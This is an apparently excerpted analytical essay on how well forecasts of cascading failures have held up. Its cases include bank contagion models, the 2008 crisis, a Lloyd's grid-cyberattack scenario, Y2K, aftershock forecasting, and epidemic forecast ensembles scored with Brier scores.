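*Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, March 2008) explained how a banking system could survive almost every failure and still be at risk of total collapse. Its simulation had 1,000 identical banks, each with capital equal to 4% of its assets and loans to other banks equal to 20%. Each bank divided its lending equally among its borrowers and lost the whole loan if a borrower failed. A bank with four borrowers would lose 5% of its assets if one of them failed, which is more than its capital. A bank with ten borrowers would lose only 2% from one failure, but three failures would cost it 6% and make it fail.

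Gai and Kapadia connected the banks at random, made one fail and repeated this 1,000 times for each average number of connections. They counted an episode as contagion only if more than 5% of the banks defaulted. When banks had three or four borrowers on average, contagion occurred about 80% of the time. With more than eight, it occurred at most five times in 1,000, but each time every bank failed. Extra connections spread a loss more thinly, but they also make it more likely that a surviving bank has lent to several of the banks that fail.

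A good record is therefore weak evidence that such a system is safe. If each bank failure had a 5 in 1,000 chance of causing a total collapse, there would still be a 61% chance that 100 failures in a row would cause no collapse. Gai and Kapadia similarly warned against taking comfort from a system's resilience to past shocks.

The all-or-nothing result is probably due in part to the banks being identical, with the same breaking point. Real banking systems have a few large hubs. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025) describes simulations in which hubs made the system more stable when a random bank failed, but more fragile when a hub failed.

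### A limit on losses from direct loans

Glasserman and Young (2013), in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, worked out how much damage direct loans could do without needing to know who had lent to whom. When a bank loses money on its outside assets, meaning everything except its claims on other banks, its own capital absorbs the first part of the loss. Its creditors bear the rest, and only some of them are banks. The most it can pass on to other banks is therefore:

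(outside assets − capital) × share of its debts owed to other banks

One bank's failure can't bring down a whole group of other banks through direct loans if the group's total capital exceeds this limit. For 50 large European banks in 2011, the limit averaged 3.2 times the failing bank's own capital. At that ratio, a bank with £10 billion of capital could not bring down both of two banks with £20 billion each, even if its outside assets became worthless.

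Glasserman and Young also compared expected losses with and without loans between banks. If losses on outside assets give each bank no more than a 1% chance of default, the loans add at most 1.75% to expected losses. Adding large bankruptcy costs raises the limit to 4.2%. But the limit is proportional to the chance of default, so it is least reassuring in a crisis, when many banks are close to failing. If each bank had a 20% chance of default, the loans could add as much as 35%.

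They concluded that large losses require something more than unpaid loans, such as forced asset sales, a shortage of credit or a loss of confidence. They did not conclude that financial contagion is unimportant.

### How trouble spread in 2008

Lehman Brothers, a large American investment bank, went bankrupt in September 2008. According to Upper, no major institution failed because of its direct losses on Lehman, although massive government support may have prevented such failures.

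Much of the damage came from lenders withdrawing funding. In the basic simulation, a borrower that can't repay causes trouble for its lender. But a lender can also cause trouble for a borrower by refusing to renew a loan. Lehman had found it increasingly hard to borrow as investors came to doubt that it would repay. After it failed, losses on its debt set off a run on large money market funds, which pool investors' cash and lend it for short periods. None of the simulations included these funds.

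Forced sales can spread losses between firms that have never lent to each other. When a firm sells assets to raise cash, the sale lowers their price, and everyone else who holds them loses money. In the three-bank example, suppose lenders lose only 40% of each loan, so that B and C would survive A's default. But B and C each hold £80 million of the mortgage bonds that A has to sell, and the sale lowers the price by 5%, so each loses £4 million. B has also lost £4 million on its loan to A. It could have survived either loss alone, but together they make it default. C then loses £3.2 million on its loan to B, on top of £2.4 million on its loan to A and £4 million on the bonds. Its losses total £9.6 million, and it defaults too.

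Loss of confidence does harm before anyone defaults, because a debt loses value as soon as investors doubt that the borrower will pay. Glasserman and Young cite an estimate by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, of losses in 2007–2009 from the risk that the other party to a contract would not pay. About two-thirds came from such falls in value and a third from actual defaults. Uncertainty about who had lent to Lehman and other firms near bankruptcy also brought much of the financial system to a standstill. Upper thinks a simulation with good data on the big investment banks might have reduced that uncertainty, even if it could not have predicted the crisis.

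### Did the models give false comfort?

The estimates of contagion through direct loans may well have been about right, but they left out the routes that mattered most in 2008, so anyone who read them as the probability of a financial crisis would have been falsely reassured. It is less clear that officials made this mistake. Upper writes that the models "clearly did not predict the crisis", but also that, as far as he knew, they played no significant role in policy decisions during it.

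Researchers already knew about some of the missing routes of contagion. In a 2006 study that Upper reviewed, Müller simulated what would happen if every bank in Switzerland called in its loans to other banks at once. Banks with almost 90% of the system's assets ran out of cash, while banks with just under 5% became insolvent. Counting only insolvencies would have missed most of the danger. Gai and Kapadia included falling asset prices, but only after a bank had defaulted, and they said this probably understated the effect.

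Upper doubts that adding more routes of contagion to the models would have been enough. Researchers could have modelled the run on money market funds, but he can hardly imagine anyone choosing to do so without hindsight. The specialists interviewed after the Boulder floods faced the same limit.

Like power-grid models, bank simulations seem more useful for finding dangerous initial failures than for predicting what follows. In Upper's work on Germany, some banks appeared as likely sources of contagion however he specified the model. A study of Mexico found that the failure of some small banks could bring down others, a risk that regulators had apparently overlooked. In *Rethinking the financial network*, Haldane (2009) suggested protecting such banks first, as epidemiologists do with "super-spreaders" of disease.

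### Stress tests of the whole financial system

An ordinary stress test checks whether a bank could survive a severe downturn. The Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario also examines how banks and other financial firms would react, and whether their reactions would make things worse for one another. The Bank's second such exercise began in December 2025 and covers private markets, which finance companies without using public stock and bond markets. The Bank's *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes* explained that these markets had grown significantly over two decades and had not yet faced an economic downturn at their current size.

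In June 2026 the Bank sent the more than 40 participating firms a scenario of a severe five-year global recession. In the scenario, share prices fall by 35%, inflation reaches 7% and the British economy shrinks by 4%, according to the Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026). The trigger is a geopolitical shock that disrupts supply chains, not the AI-enabled cyberattacks that regulators warned about in 2026.

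The exercise has two rounds so that the Bank can account for interactions between firms, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE launches system-wide exploratory scenario exercise focussing on private markets* (2025). For example, ten funds might each plan to raise cash by selling similar loans, which could work if only one fund sold but fail if all ten did. Accounting for these interactions partly answers Upper's main criticism of the older simulations, in which banks "sit tight" while their borrowers get into trouble. Including firms other than banks also fills a gap that mattered in 2008.

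These are good reasons to expect a more realistic picture, but they are not evidence of better forecasts. The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) describes a hypothetical shock, which the Bank says is "not a forecast" of economic conditions, so it won't count against the exercise if no such recession comes. A fairer test would compare what firms do in a real downturn with what they told the Bank they would do. The two may differ, for example if a fund manager who expected to keep her loans sells them when her investors ask for their money back.

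The Bank plans to publish its final report in early 2027. If firms respond by keeping more cash, the exercise could help prevent the damage it describes, as Kennedy's warning about nuclear weapons may have done.

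## What became of earlier warnings of technological cascades?

Insurers, like central banks, use hypothetical disasters to test whether they could survive real ones. *Business Blackout* (2015), by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a hypothetical cyberattack on the US power grid that leaves 93 million people without electricity and costs the economy between $243 billion and just over $1 trillion.

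In the scenario, hackers hide malicious software in the control rooms of power plants in the north-eastern United States. In July they use it to wreck 50 generators. The grid becomes unstable, other generators disconnect to avoid damage, and 15 states and Washington DC lose power. Utilities restore power to about half of the area within three days, but parts of New York City wait up to two weeks. Water pumps stop, ports close and card payments fail. Looting breaks out as the outage continues, and by the second week there is general unrest in many communities.

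| Version | Generators wrecked | Weeks until 90% have power | Average days without power | Direct losses | Lost output over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 50 | 2 | 3.78 | $60.9bn | $243bn |
| Longer outage | 50 | 3 | 8.08 | $130.2bn | $544bn |
| Most extreme | 100 | 4 | 13.83 | $222.8bn | $1,024bn |

The totals depend heavily on the modellers' assumption that the affected area would lose all its exports, and half its consumption and labour productivity, for as long as the power was out.

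Reuters (2015) headlined its story on a Lloyd's scenario *Cyber attack on U.S. power grid could cost economy $1 trillion*, using the figure for the scenario's most extreme version. Lloyd's had called the scenario a stress test, "not a prediction", and said it was unlikely to happen. It did place the scenario within the 1-in-200 benchmark that insurers must be able to withstand, which implies a chance of roughly 0.5% or more in any year. At 0.5% a year, there is a 95% chance of no such attack in ten years, so the absence of one in the decade that followed is very weak evidence against the estimate.

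Lloyd's could assume the attack would succeed because it wanted to know what insurers would owe in that case. A government deciding how much to spend on protecting the grid also needs to know how likely each step is.

### Checking the chain link by link

In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) examines the fear that a hostile state will hack a power grid, cause a mass blackout and so set off riots. This sequence has never happened, so he looks for evidence on each step separately.

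For the first link, he uses a list of 873 cyber operations between 2005 and 2023 kept by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Only eight destroyed data or sabotaged equipment in the energy sector. The most damaging cyberattack on a power grid, by Russia in Ukraine in 2015, cut off power to 230,000 people for one to six hours. In April 2022 Russia tried to cut power to about 2 million Ukrainians with a cyberattack and failed. That November its bombardment left 4.5 million without power.

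Johansmeyer also doubts that a blackout would cost as much as Lloyd's estimated. The 2003 blackout affected 50 million people and cost less than $10 billion. The Lloyd's scenario affects less than twice as many people but costs at least 24 times as much.

This comparison leaves out how long people go without power. If everyone affected in 2003 had been cut off for 29 hours, the length Johansmeyer gives, $10 billion would come to about $165 per person per day. The mildest Lloyd's version comes to about $690, roughly four times as much, before allowing for inflation. Its direct losses alone come to about $175, close to the 2003 figure. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from indirect losses in later years, such as those from broken supply chains and lost confidence. These losses come late in the chain, where there is the least evidence.

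Lloyd's published an even more expensive scenario in 2023, in which a cyberattack on the financial system costs $3.5 trillion. Johansmeyer replies that no cyber incident has yet cost more than $40 billion, and that all the catastrophic ones since 1998 together cost about $326 billion. But the largest loss so far is a poor guide to the largest possible one, especially if cyber losses are heavy-tailed, as blackout sizes are.

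Johansmeyer's evidence on the last link, from blackout to riots, comes mainly from hurricanes. In August 2021 Hurricane Ida cut power to more than a million households in Louisiana, many of them for over a week and in extreme heat. The state was still dealing with the pandemic and damage from another major hurricane a year earlier. More than 80 people died, but there was no civil unrest. An insurance database of American catastrophes since 1949 contains no case of unrest linked to a natural disaster.

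New York City lost power in 1965, 1977 and 2003, but only the 1977 blackout led to serious unrest. It lasted 25 hours, and the unrest may have caused up to 80% of the economic damage. The 1965 blackout happened in similar conditions but didn't lead to riots. Johansmeyer attributes the difference to grievances that New Yorkers already had in 1977. Averaging the three blackouts would put the probability that a blackout leads to serious unrest at one in three, which is probably too low for a city as tense as New York was in 1977 and too high for most others.

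### Are hurricanes a fair test?

Eight operations out of 873 can't be read as a success rate, because most of the 873 were espionage, and spies usually want the power to stay on. The number of serious attempts to cause a blackout that failed would be more useful, but many of those probably remain secret. States may also save their best attacks for a war. The war in Ukraine partly answers that objection, since Russia had every reason to use what it had and did far more damage with bombs.

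Johansmeyer argues that victims can usually reverse the damage from a cyberattack quickly. That was true in Ukraine in 2015, when power was back within hours. But the software used in 2022 was designed to make power harder to restore. In the mildest version of the Lloyd's scenario, the wrecked generators are out of service for three and a half months on average.

Hurricanes differ from cyberattacks in ways that could make riots more or less likely. Forecasters give days of warning, so people can leave or buy food, and repair crews come from other states. That help would be harder to arrange if 15 states had lost power at once. But a hurricane also destroys homes, so the calm after Ida is fairly strong evidence that a week without power doesn't usually cause riots. It is weaker evidence about the second week, when unrest becomes general in the Lloyd's scenario. A study that Johansmeyer cites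 found only 34 blackouts worldwide that lasted more than 100 hours between 1965 and 2015.

How often natural disasters lead to unrest is also in dispute. Johansmeyer counts 22 cases worldwide since 1970, while two earlier studies put the total at 176 and 225. His count comes from an insurance database he used to run, which would miss unrest that did little insured damage. He now works in reinsurance and studies how exaggerated fears keep investors out of cyber insurance, so he may be inclined to play down the danger. Lloyd's also has a commercial interest, since people who worry about cyberattacks buy insurance.

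An attacker could also choose a moment when a city was already tense, which would make riots, the last link in the chain, more likely. Johansmeyer replies that large riots are rare even then. He is probably right that riots are the weakest part of the warning, but the risk of hospitals and waterworks losing power is enough reason for a government to protect the grid, even if no riots would follow.

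Johansmeyer also thinks cyberattacks have done so little damage partly because defences have improved. More than 90% of the losses from cyber catastrophes since 1998 came in the first ten years. If better defences explain this, the record can't show what would have happened if the warnings had been ignored.

### The year 2000 problem

The year 2000 computer problem (Y2K) raises the same difficulty. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so on 1 January 2000 they might read "00" as 1900 and stop working or produce wrong results. People feared that bad data would pass from one computer to the next, and that local failures would spread through the world's power, telephone and trade networks. Some organisations expected whole regions or countries to lose electricity, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a UN-backed body that helped governments share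 information.

Other forecasts were much milder. A US Senate committee told Americans in early 1999 to expect "a bump in the road" and no major breakdown of essential services, according to Internet Scout's summary of *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. The committee expected the worst effects abroad and was particularly worried about Russia's nuclear power and missile systems. From September 1999 the Cooperation Center predicted few serious disruptions, if any.

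The United States spent about $100 billion preparing for the Y2K bug, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate committee's final report. The report cites estimates of $320 billion and $500 billion worldwide.

On the day, very little went wrong. The Senate committee lists late payments from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, double billing by some credit card companies, and trouble with emergency telephone lines in several places. A spy satellite system worked poorly for a time, and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage. Companies and governments fixed most of the faults quickly, and none caused serious disruption.

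The official record certainly leaves out some faults. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported none to the Cooperation Center's website, although reliable news services had reported incidents in those countries. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, said many people overseas were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, Deseret News reported in *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. But a long national blackout would have been hard to hide, so under-reporting can't explain why the feared cascades never appeared.

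The warnings also caused some trouble themselves. People stockpiled goods, and at least one bank ran out of cash and closed for a day.

### The countries that did little

Critics soon pointed to countries such as Italy and Russia, which had spent far less and had few problems, as Computer Weekly noted in *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*. They argued that those countries should have suffered if the danger had been real.

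The Cooperation Center used an index of spending, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country, to compare 50 countries. Sweden scored $318 and Bulgaria $2, a gap that Bulgaria's having fewer computers can't by itself explain, given the adjustment. Yet the Center found no significant difference in outcomes between early and late starters.

*Reflection on Y2K* (Young, 2000) reports from surveys that even companies that started Y2K repairs late usually met the deadline. Falling prices may explain much of this. In 1996 experts expected repairs to cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and thought a shortage of programmers would push the price above $4 by 1998. Instead, automated tools brought it down to a few cents. Late starters also knew where to look for problems, because others had already tested the lifts, power stations and telephone exchanges.

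Some countries prepared more than outsiders realised. Multinational companies repaired their own sites abroad and pressed their hosts to prepare, and many organisations made repairs in the last two months of 1999. Other organisations set their computers' clocks back, which kept them running but left the fault in place. Less computerised countries were also more used to coping when things went wrong, as The CFO argued in *Y2K aftermath*.

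A hypothetical example shows how much these explanations matter. Suppose someone starts out thinking the danger was equally likely to be real or imaginary. She also thinks that if it was real, each unprepared country had an independent 50% chance of serious disruption, so five such countries would all escape only 3% of the time. After seeing five escape, she should lower her estimate of the chance that the danger was real from 50% to 3%. But if late repairs had cut each country's risk to 10%, all five would escape 59% of the time, and she should lower her estimate only to 37%.

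The low spenders' experience is therefore decent evidence that other countries could have spent less, but much weaker evidence that nobody had to spend anything, because the low spenders used tools and test results that the early starters had paid for. If every country had waited, the repairs might not have become so cheap.

### Payrolls and power stations

The warnings seem to have been much more accurate for some kinds of computer than for others. Business and financial software uses dates constantly, to calculate interest or decide who is due a pension. The Cooperation Center is certain that many of these systems would have stopped completely without repairs.

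Power and telephone companies worried more about embedded chips, the small processors built into industrial equipment. In 1998 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, cited expert estimates that 1% to 3% of the perhaps 25 billion chips worldwide would fail, which would mean at least 250 million failures. Tests in the last three months of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%, according to the Senate committee. At that rate, about 250,000 chips would fail.

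Even a chip that failed might not stop anything. The Cooperation Center found that "failure" in electricity and telecommunications often meant that managers received wrong information, such as a log with the wrong date, while the service continued. The Center complained that people too often forgot to ask "So what?" when they heard that a system wasn't ready. When faults did appear in critical infrastructure, operators dealt with them without interrupting service, as they routinely do with other technical problems.

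Health care was one of the least prepared sectors in early 1999, so it offers a rough comparison with better-prepared ones. The Center says that concerns about medical devices proved accurate. But the reported faults were minor and did not spread into a wider breakdown. This is consistent with a danger that was real for individual machines but less likely to spread than people had feared.

The repairs probably prevented a great deal of trouble with payments, payrolls and records, but the forecasts of widespread power failures were probably wrong from the start. Critics of the spending didn't necessarily think all of it was wasted. Computerworld reported that the research company IDC estimated the world had overspent by about $70 billion, less than a quarter of IDC's estimate of total spending.

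Most of the people who judged the Y2K effort a success had taken part in it. The Senate committee called the spending necessary and devoted part of its report to its own contributions. The committee based its argument on what it knew in 1998 and early 1999, when experts still expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail. Spending heavily may have been reasonable then, even though the forecast behind it was wrong.

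### Judging a warning after people have acted on it

Little went wrong on New Year's Day 2000, which we would expect whether the Y2K repairs worked or were unnecessary. To tell which is true, we need evidence that we would expect in only one of those cases.

The best comparison group is an unrepaired copy of the same system. A company could keep its old payroll program, run it on an isolated computer with the date set to January 2000, and see whether it still processed the payroll. No one can copy a whole country such as Italy, so comparisons between countries will always be open to dispute. They are most useful when the countries depend on similar technology and someone has checked what the unprepared one actually did.

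Faults found during repairs are also evidence, because they exist whether or not the disaster comes. In 1998 auditors checked 100,000 personal computers in the United Kingdom and found that 25% could not handle the date change to 2000. This makes it hard to call the problem a hoax, but the count does not show whether the faults would have caused other failures. If a clerk could fix the fault by typing in the correct date, even a million such computers might not have caused a cascade. A useful repair log would therefore record what each fault would have done, and would preferably be kept by someone whose pay did not depend on the number of faults found.

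Companies and governments reported hundreds of Y2K faults that had escaped repair, and none grew into a serious disruption. This is some evidence that such faults tend not to spread, but people had repaired the most critical systems first, so the faults that remained were probably the least dangerous. A fault in an unrepaired payment system might have spread further.

Near misses need similar care. The failed attack on Ukraine's grid in April 2022 could have caused the largest blackout ever produced by hackers. Johansmeyer points out that people often say an incident could have been worse but seldom that it could have been milder. It helps to ask what stopped the attack and whether the same defence would work again. If a safety device has stopped ten attacks in a row, that is better evidence that the next will fail than if an engineer happened to notice something odd.

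People can often check the early steps of a predicted cascade before the last one is due. According to the OECD, programs that made calculations about dates after 2000 were already failing by 1998, so people could see whether those errors reached other systems. Tests of embedded chips could also have corrected the forecast sooner. The estimated failure rate fell from 2% to 0.001%, a factor of 2,000, but only in the last months of 1999, when organisations had already spent much of the money.

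Forecasters who warn of a hacked power grid could likewise write down now how long they expect operators to take to restore power after an attack. Someone who had expected weeks would have had to explain why the Ukrainian outages of 2015 lasted only hours. Without an estimate made beforehand, it is easy to credit the defences whenever an attack does little harm.

Forecasters closer to the problem may also predict better. The Cooperation Center found that national Y2K coordinators almost always predicted outcomes better than outsiders. The coordinators tended to be cautious, knowing they would have to answer for a false reassurance, though outsiders suspected them of playing down the danger. Finland's gas company, which depended completely on Russian gas, correctly dismissed others' worries about the supply. The Center worked closely with these coordinators, so an independent comparison of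 their forecasts would be more convincing.

A National Academies study of the US Air Force's Y2K preparations found surprisingly little analysis of Y2K after 1 January 2000, and suggests that many people lost interest because they saw it as a non-event or a hoax. Companies had just spent years listing their systems and testing them for faults. Researchers could have used those records to settle much of the argument if they had collected them before the companies threw them away.

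## Where have cascade forecasts proved reliable, and why there?

Y2K warnings could be tested on only one date. Seismologists and epidemiologists also forecast cascades, but they do so weekly or even daily, then check their forecasts against what happened. Their records show how good cascade forecasts can be when conditions are favourable.

### How one earthquake leads to others

Thousands of aftershocks can follow a large earthquake, over periods that range from seconds to years. Many official forecasts use the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model. It treats every earthquake, including each aftershock, as a possible cause of more, as *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (2026) explains. In a simple form, the model is:

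expected earthquakes per day = background rate + the contributions of all earlier earthquakes

one earthquake's contribution = K × 10^(a × magnitude) ÷ (days since it happened + c)^p

Forecasters estimate K, a, c and p from past earthquakes. Suppose a and p are both 1 and c is tiny. A magnitude 6 earthquake then sets off ten times as many aftershocks as a magnitude 5. If the magnitude 6 is directly setting off 50 aftershocks a day one day later, the rate will fall to five a day after ten days and one every two days after 100 days. Real sequences are more uneven, because a large aftershock starts a burst of its own. To make a forecast, seismologists run the model thousands of times from the present and see how often each outcome occurs.

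Seismologists call the propagation rate of such a sequence its branching ratio, as *Correlation between the parameters of the rate equation for simple aftershock sequences* notes.

### How the aftershock forecasts did

The U.S. Geological Survey issues an aftershock forecast about 20 minutes after most American earthquakes above magnitude 5 and updates it 75 times in the first year, according to its paper *An interactive viewer to improve operational aftershock forecasts*. *A Prospect of Earthquake Prediction Research* (2013) criticized the forecasts of the time for taking a day or more, by which point the strongest aftershock had already struck in most sequences.

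On 7 January 2020 a magnitude 6.4 earthquake damaged south-western Puerto Rico. The USGS published aftershock forecasts for the next day, week, month and year, each with a range that was supposed to have a 95% chance of containing the number of aftershocks. Van der Elst, Hardebeck and Michael (2023) reported in *A Three-Year Update on the Performance of the USGS Aftershock Forecasts* that close to 95% of the counts over three years fell inside those ranges. The stated chances of at least one aftershock of a given size were also consistent with how often such aftershocks occurred. All three researchers work for the USGS, but it had published the forecasts in advance, so nobody could adjust them later. The main weakness was that the model only partly allowed for large aftershocks becoming relatively rarer as the sequence went on.

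The USGS did less well in July 2019 at Ridgecrest, California. Its forecasts after a magnitude 6.4 earthquake were accurate until a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck. Later forecasts alternated between predicting too few aftershocks and too many, especially at a range of one month. Hardebeck, Michael and Page (2020), in *Aftershock Forecasts Following the M6.4 and M7.1 Ridgecrest, California Earthquakes*, suspected that the cause was the model, an older one in which the rate of aftershocks falls smoothly, without bursts when aftershocks trigger their own aftershocks. Data from Puerto Rico give that explanation some support. Van der Elst, Hardebeck and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of the U.S. Geological Survey public aftershock forecast*, compared the older model with ETAS, which includes those bursts, on the first year of data there and found ETAS substantially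 better.

Two sequences are a small sample, and *User-Centered Evaluation of the Performance of U.S. Geological Survey Aftershock Forecasts* (Schneider, Barall and colleagues, 2025) reports that the USGS had evaluated its forecasts for only a few important ones by 2025. Italy's forecasts have been tested more broadly. Every midnight, and after each earthquake of magnitude 3.5 or more, an official system there estimates the chance of a magnitude 4 earthquake in the coming week in each of 8,993 small areas. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting in Italy* (Spassiani, Falcone and colleagues, 2023) compared these estimates with the 172 magnitude 4 earthquakes between January 2013 and May 2020.

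The forecasts agreed well with events except during the destructive sequence in central Italy in 2016 and 2017, when there were more earthquakes than predicted. Just after a strong shock, the seismic network misses many of the smaller ones, so the model has too little data. It also needs time to estimate how many aftershocks a new sequence will produce. When the team left out the day after each of the six strongest earthquakes, the predicted and observed totals agreed, but the probabilities matched well only when they left out the whole sequence. These exclusions help explain the error, but people need the forecasts most on the days just after a strong earthquake.

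Even an accurate forecast may be of limited help in deciding when to act. If Italian officials had raised an alarm whenever the weekly chance of an earthquake exceeded about 1 in 36,000, the alarms would have covered 95% of the cases in which one followed. But only about one alarm in 4,300 would have been followed by an earthquake.

Seismologists are also better at predicting how many aftershocks there will be than which fault will move next. Cal OES's *California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council Meeting Presentation Aftershock and Foreshock Probabilities* puts the chance that the Ridgecrest earthquakes would set off the nearby Garlock fault at 0.65% when the magnitude 7.1 earthquake is treated as a single point. When the modellers used the rupture's real length, the chance rose to between 1.7% and 5.1%, depending on how far south they thought it went. Power-grid models have the same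 weakness.

### Forecasting epidemics

An infection also spreads in generations, and epidemiologists call its propagation rate the reproduction number. Since 2013 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has asked outside teams to forecast influenza every season, and in 2020 it began doing the same for COVID-19. Each team gives a range of figures for the coming weeks, and the organisers combine the teams' forecasts into one, called an ensemble. They compare the ensemble and each team's forecast with a baseline forecast that next week will look like this week.

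Over 79 weeks in 2020 and 2021, a combined forecast of COVID-19 deaths was more accurate than every model that contributed to it (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*).

Forecasts of COVID-19 cases were much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) examined about 9.7 million of them. At state level, only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% ranges for the following week contained the true figure less than half the time. The same happened in later waves, and in December 2021 the CDC stopped posting the forecasts. In the last set, made as Omicron was spreading, the number of cases fell outside the range in most places even one week ahead.

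Deaths were probably easier to forecast than cases because most people who die within two weeks of a forecast are already infected when it is made. A forecast of cases has to predict new infections.

Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, tested forecasts of weekly influenza hospital admissions. They used a score that rewards narrow ranges and penalises those that miss the true figure. The ensemble, which combined forecasts from the individual models, came second among 23 models in the first season and fifth among 18 in the second. Its scores were about 18% and 23% better than the baseline model's. But its 95% ranges contained the true figure less than 95% of the time, and the shortfall grew with each extra week ahead.

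| Share of results inside the ensemble's 95% range | 2021–22 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week ahead | 89% | 86% |
| 2 weeks ahead | 86% | 82% |
| 3 weeks ahead | 85% | 79% |
| 4 weeks ahead | 83% | 78% |
| Worst single week, 1 week ahead | 75% | 29% |
| Worst single week, 4 weeks ahead | 62% | 15% |

The worst results for 2022–23 came in late November and early December, when admissions were rising steeply towards their peak. Ensembles generally predict too little when an epidemic is growing fast and too much when it is collapsing, partly because their component models differ on when the trend will reverse. Mathis and colleagues found only one model whose 95% ranges contained the actual figure more than 80% of the time through that autumn and early winter. That model relied on human judgement, but with 26 teams competing, its result could easily be luck.

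*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ensemble's 95% ranges for individual states contained 92% of results in 2023–24 and 91% in 2024–25, up from 81% in 2022–23. The teams had more past data by then, but the epidemics were also different, so it is hard to tell how much the forecasters improved.

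### Scoring yes-or-no forecasts

A forecast that a bank will fail or a government will fall has no range to check. Forecasters often score such predictions with the Brier score. For each forecast, they subtract the stated probability from 1 if the event happened and from 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The average of these squares is the score, and lower is better. (Some researchers use a version that is twice as large.)

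Suppose four people forecast, for each of ten weeks, whether there will be a strong aftershock, and two of the weeks have one.

| Forecast | Error² in the two weeks with one | Error² in the eight weeks without | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every week | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0% every week | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 20% every week | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 60% in the two right weeks, 10% in the others | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

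The person who said 20% every week is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a dangerous week from a safe one. The last forecaster can tell them apart and scores much better, despite being too cautious every week.

The Brier score is less helpful for rare cascades. If an event has a 1% chance, a forecaster who always says 1% can expect a score of 0.0099, and one who always says 0% can expect 0.0100. It would take an enormous number of forecasts to show which was right, although the difference between a 1% risk and no risk could matter a great deal to a government.

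### Forecasting tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock used scores like these to test political forecasts. Starting in the 1980s, he collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 experts. On average, the experts did little better than assigning every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules. They were most accurate about the coming year and close to chance by three to five years ahead.

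Between 2011 and 2015, Tetlock's Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers for a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Most questions, such as whether a particular leader would leave office by a given date, resolved within a year. Training that took less than an hour improved Brier scores by about 6% to 11%. The best volunteers, whom the project called superforecasters, were more accurate 300 days before a question closed than the others were at 100 days.

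Combining forecasts also helped, partly because an averaged forecast can never score worse than the average score of the forecasts in it, although the best of them may still beat it. If one person says 20%, another says 80% and the event happens, their scores are 0.64 and 0.04, an average of 0.34. Their average forecast, 50%, scores better, at 0.25. The project improved on a plain average by giving more weight to people with good records and then moving the result closer to 0% or 100%. The second adjustment was made because each person knew only part of the relevant evidence.

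Forecasts lose accuracy faster on some subjects than on others. In 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues scored forecasts that reached up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting border changes.

These results are encouraging about forecasts of single links in a cascade, at least for a year or so ahead. They are much weaker evidence about forecasts of whole chains, because a tournament question usually covers one event. Someone who is good at predicting whether a government will fall this year may have no special skill at predicting how its fall would affect a neighboring country, or the country after that.

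### What the reliable forecasts have in common

Six conditions might explain why some of these forecasts did better than others.

| Condition | A case that meets it | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| People know the mechanism | Overloaded power lines | Earthquakes set off by passing seismic waves |
| There are many small events to learn from | Aftershocks | Banks ruined by losses on loans to other banks |
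| The horizon is short | Flu admissions next week | Political events in five years |
| The system is stable | Most of the Puerto Rico sequence | COVID-19 as Omicron arrived |
| Feedback is quick | Aftershock forecasts | Y2K |
| Few people adapt to the forecast | Aftershocks | COVID-19 cases |

There is good evidence that forecasts are more reliable at short horizons, because the influenza hub lets us compare the same models on the same epidemic, varying only how far ahead they forecast. Stable conditions seem to matter even more. In 2022–23, the ensemble's coverage was on average eight percentage points lower at four weeks ahead than at one, but during the steep rise in November it fell to 29% even at one week. Mathis and colleagues note that it has been hard to identify such turning points beforehand, or the models that will do well during them.

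Knowing the mechanism helps less than one might expect. *Aftershock forecasting* (Hardebeck, Llenos and colleagues, 2024) reports that forecasts based on the physics of stress in rock sometimes match statistical ones but do not yet beat them. Engineers understand the physics of a power line far better, yet they can't reliably say which line will fail tenth in a cascade. A regular pattern in past events can be enough for a forecast even if nobody fully understands what produces it, but planners who want to stop a cascade probably also need to know how it spreads.

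Reliable cascade forecasts seem to require data on many past events, but such data isn't sufficient. Seismologists can estimate a propagation rate within days because aftershocks are common, and nobody could do the same for contagion between banks or for the fall of one government after another. But epidemiologists had data on millions of COVID-19 cases, and their forecasts still failed whenever the transmission rate changed.

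The evidence that quick feedback improves forecasts is mixed. In simulations, Schneider and colleagues found that USGS forecasts became more accurate when the model was updated using the aftershocks so far, although the forecasts also predicted too few aftershocks more often. This was an easy test, because the simulated earthquakes followed the same kind of model as the forecasts. When Frutos and colleagues gave more weight to the influenza models that had done best in recent weeks, at least one version beat the ordinary ensemble every season, but no single version did so every season both nationally and at state level. Feedback also shows users when to stop relying on a forecast. The CDC could withdraw its COVID-19 case forecasts because it had been checking them every week. People who forecast a single large disaster, such as a catastrophe caused by AI, get no such feedback.

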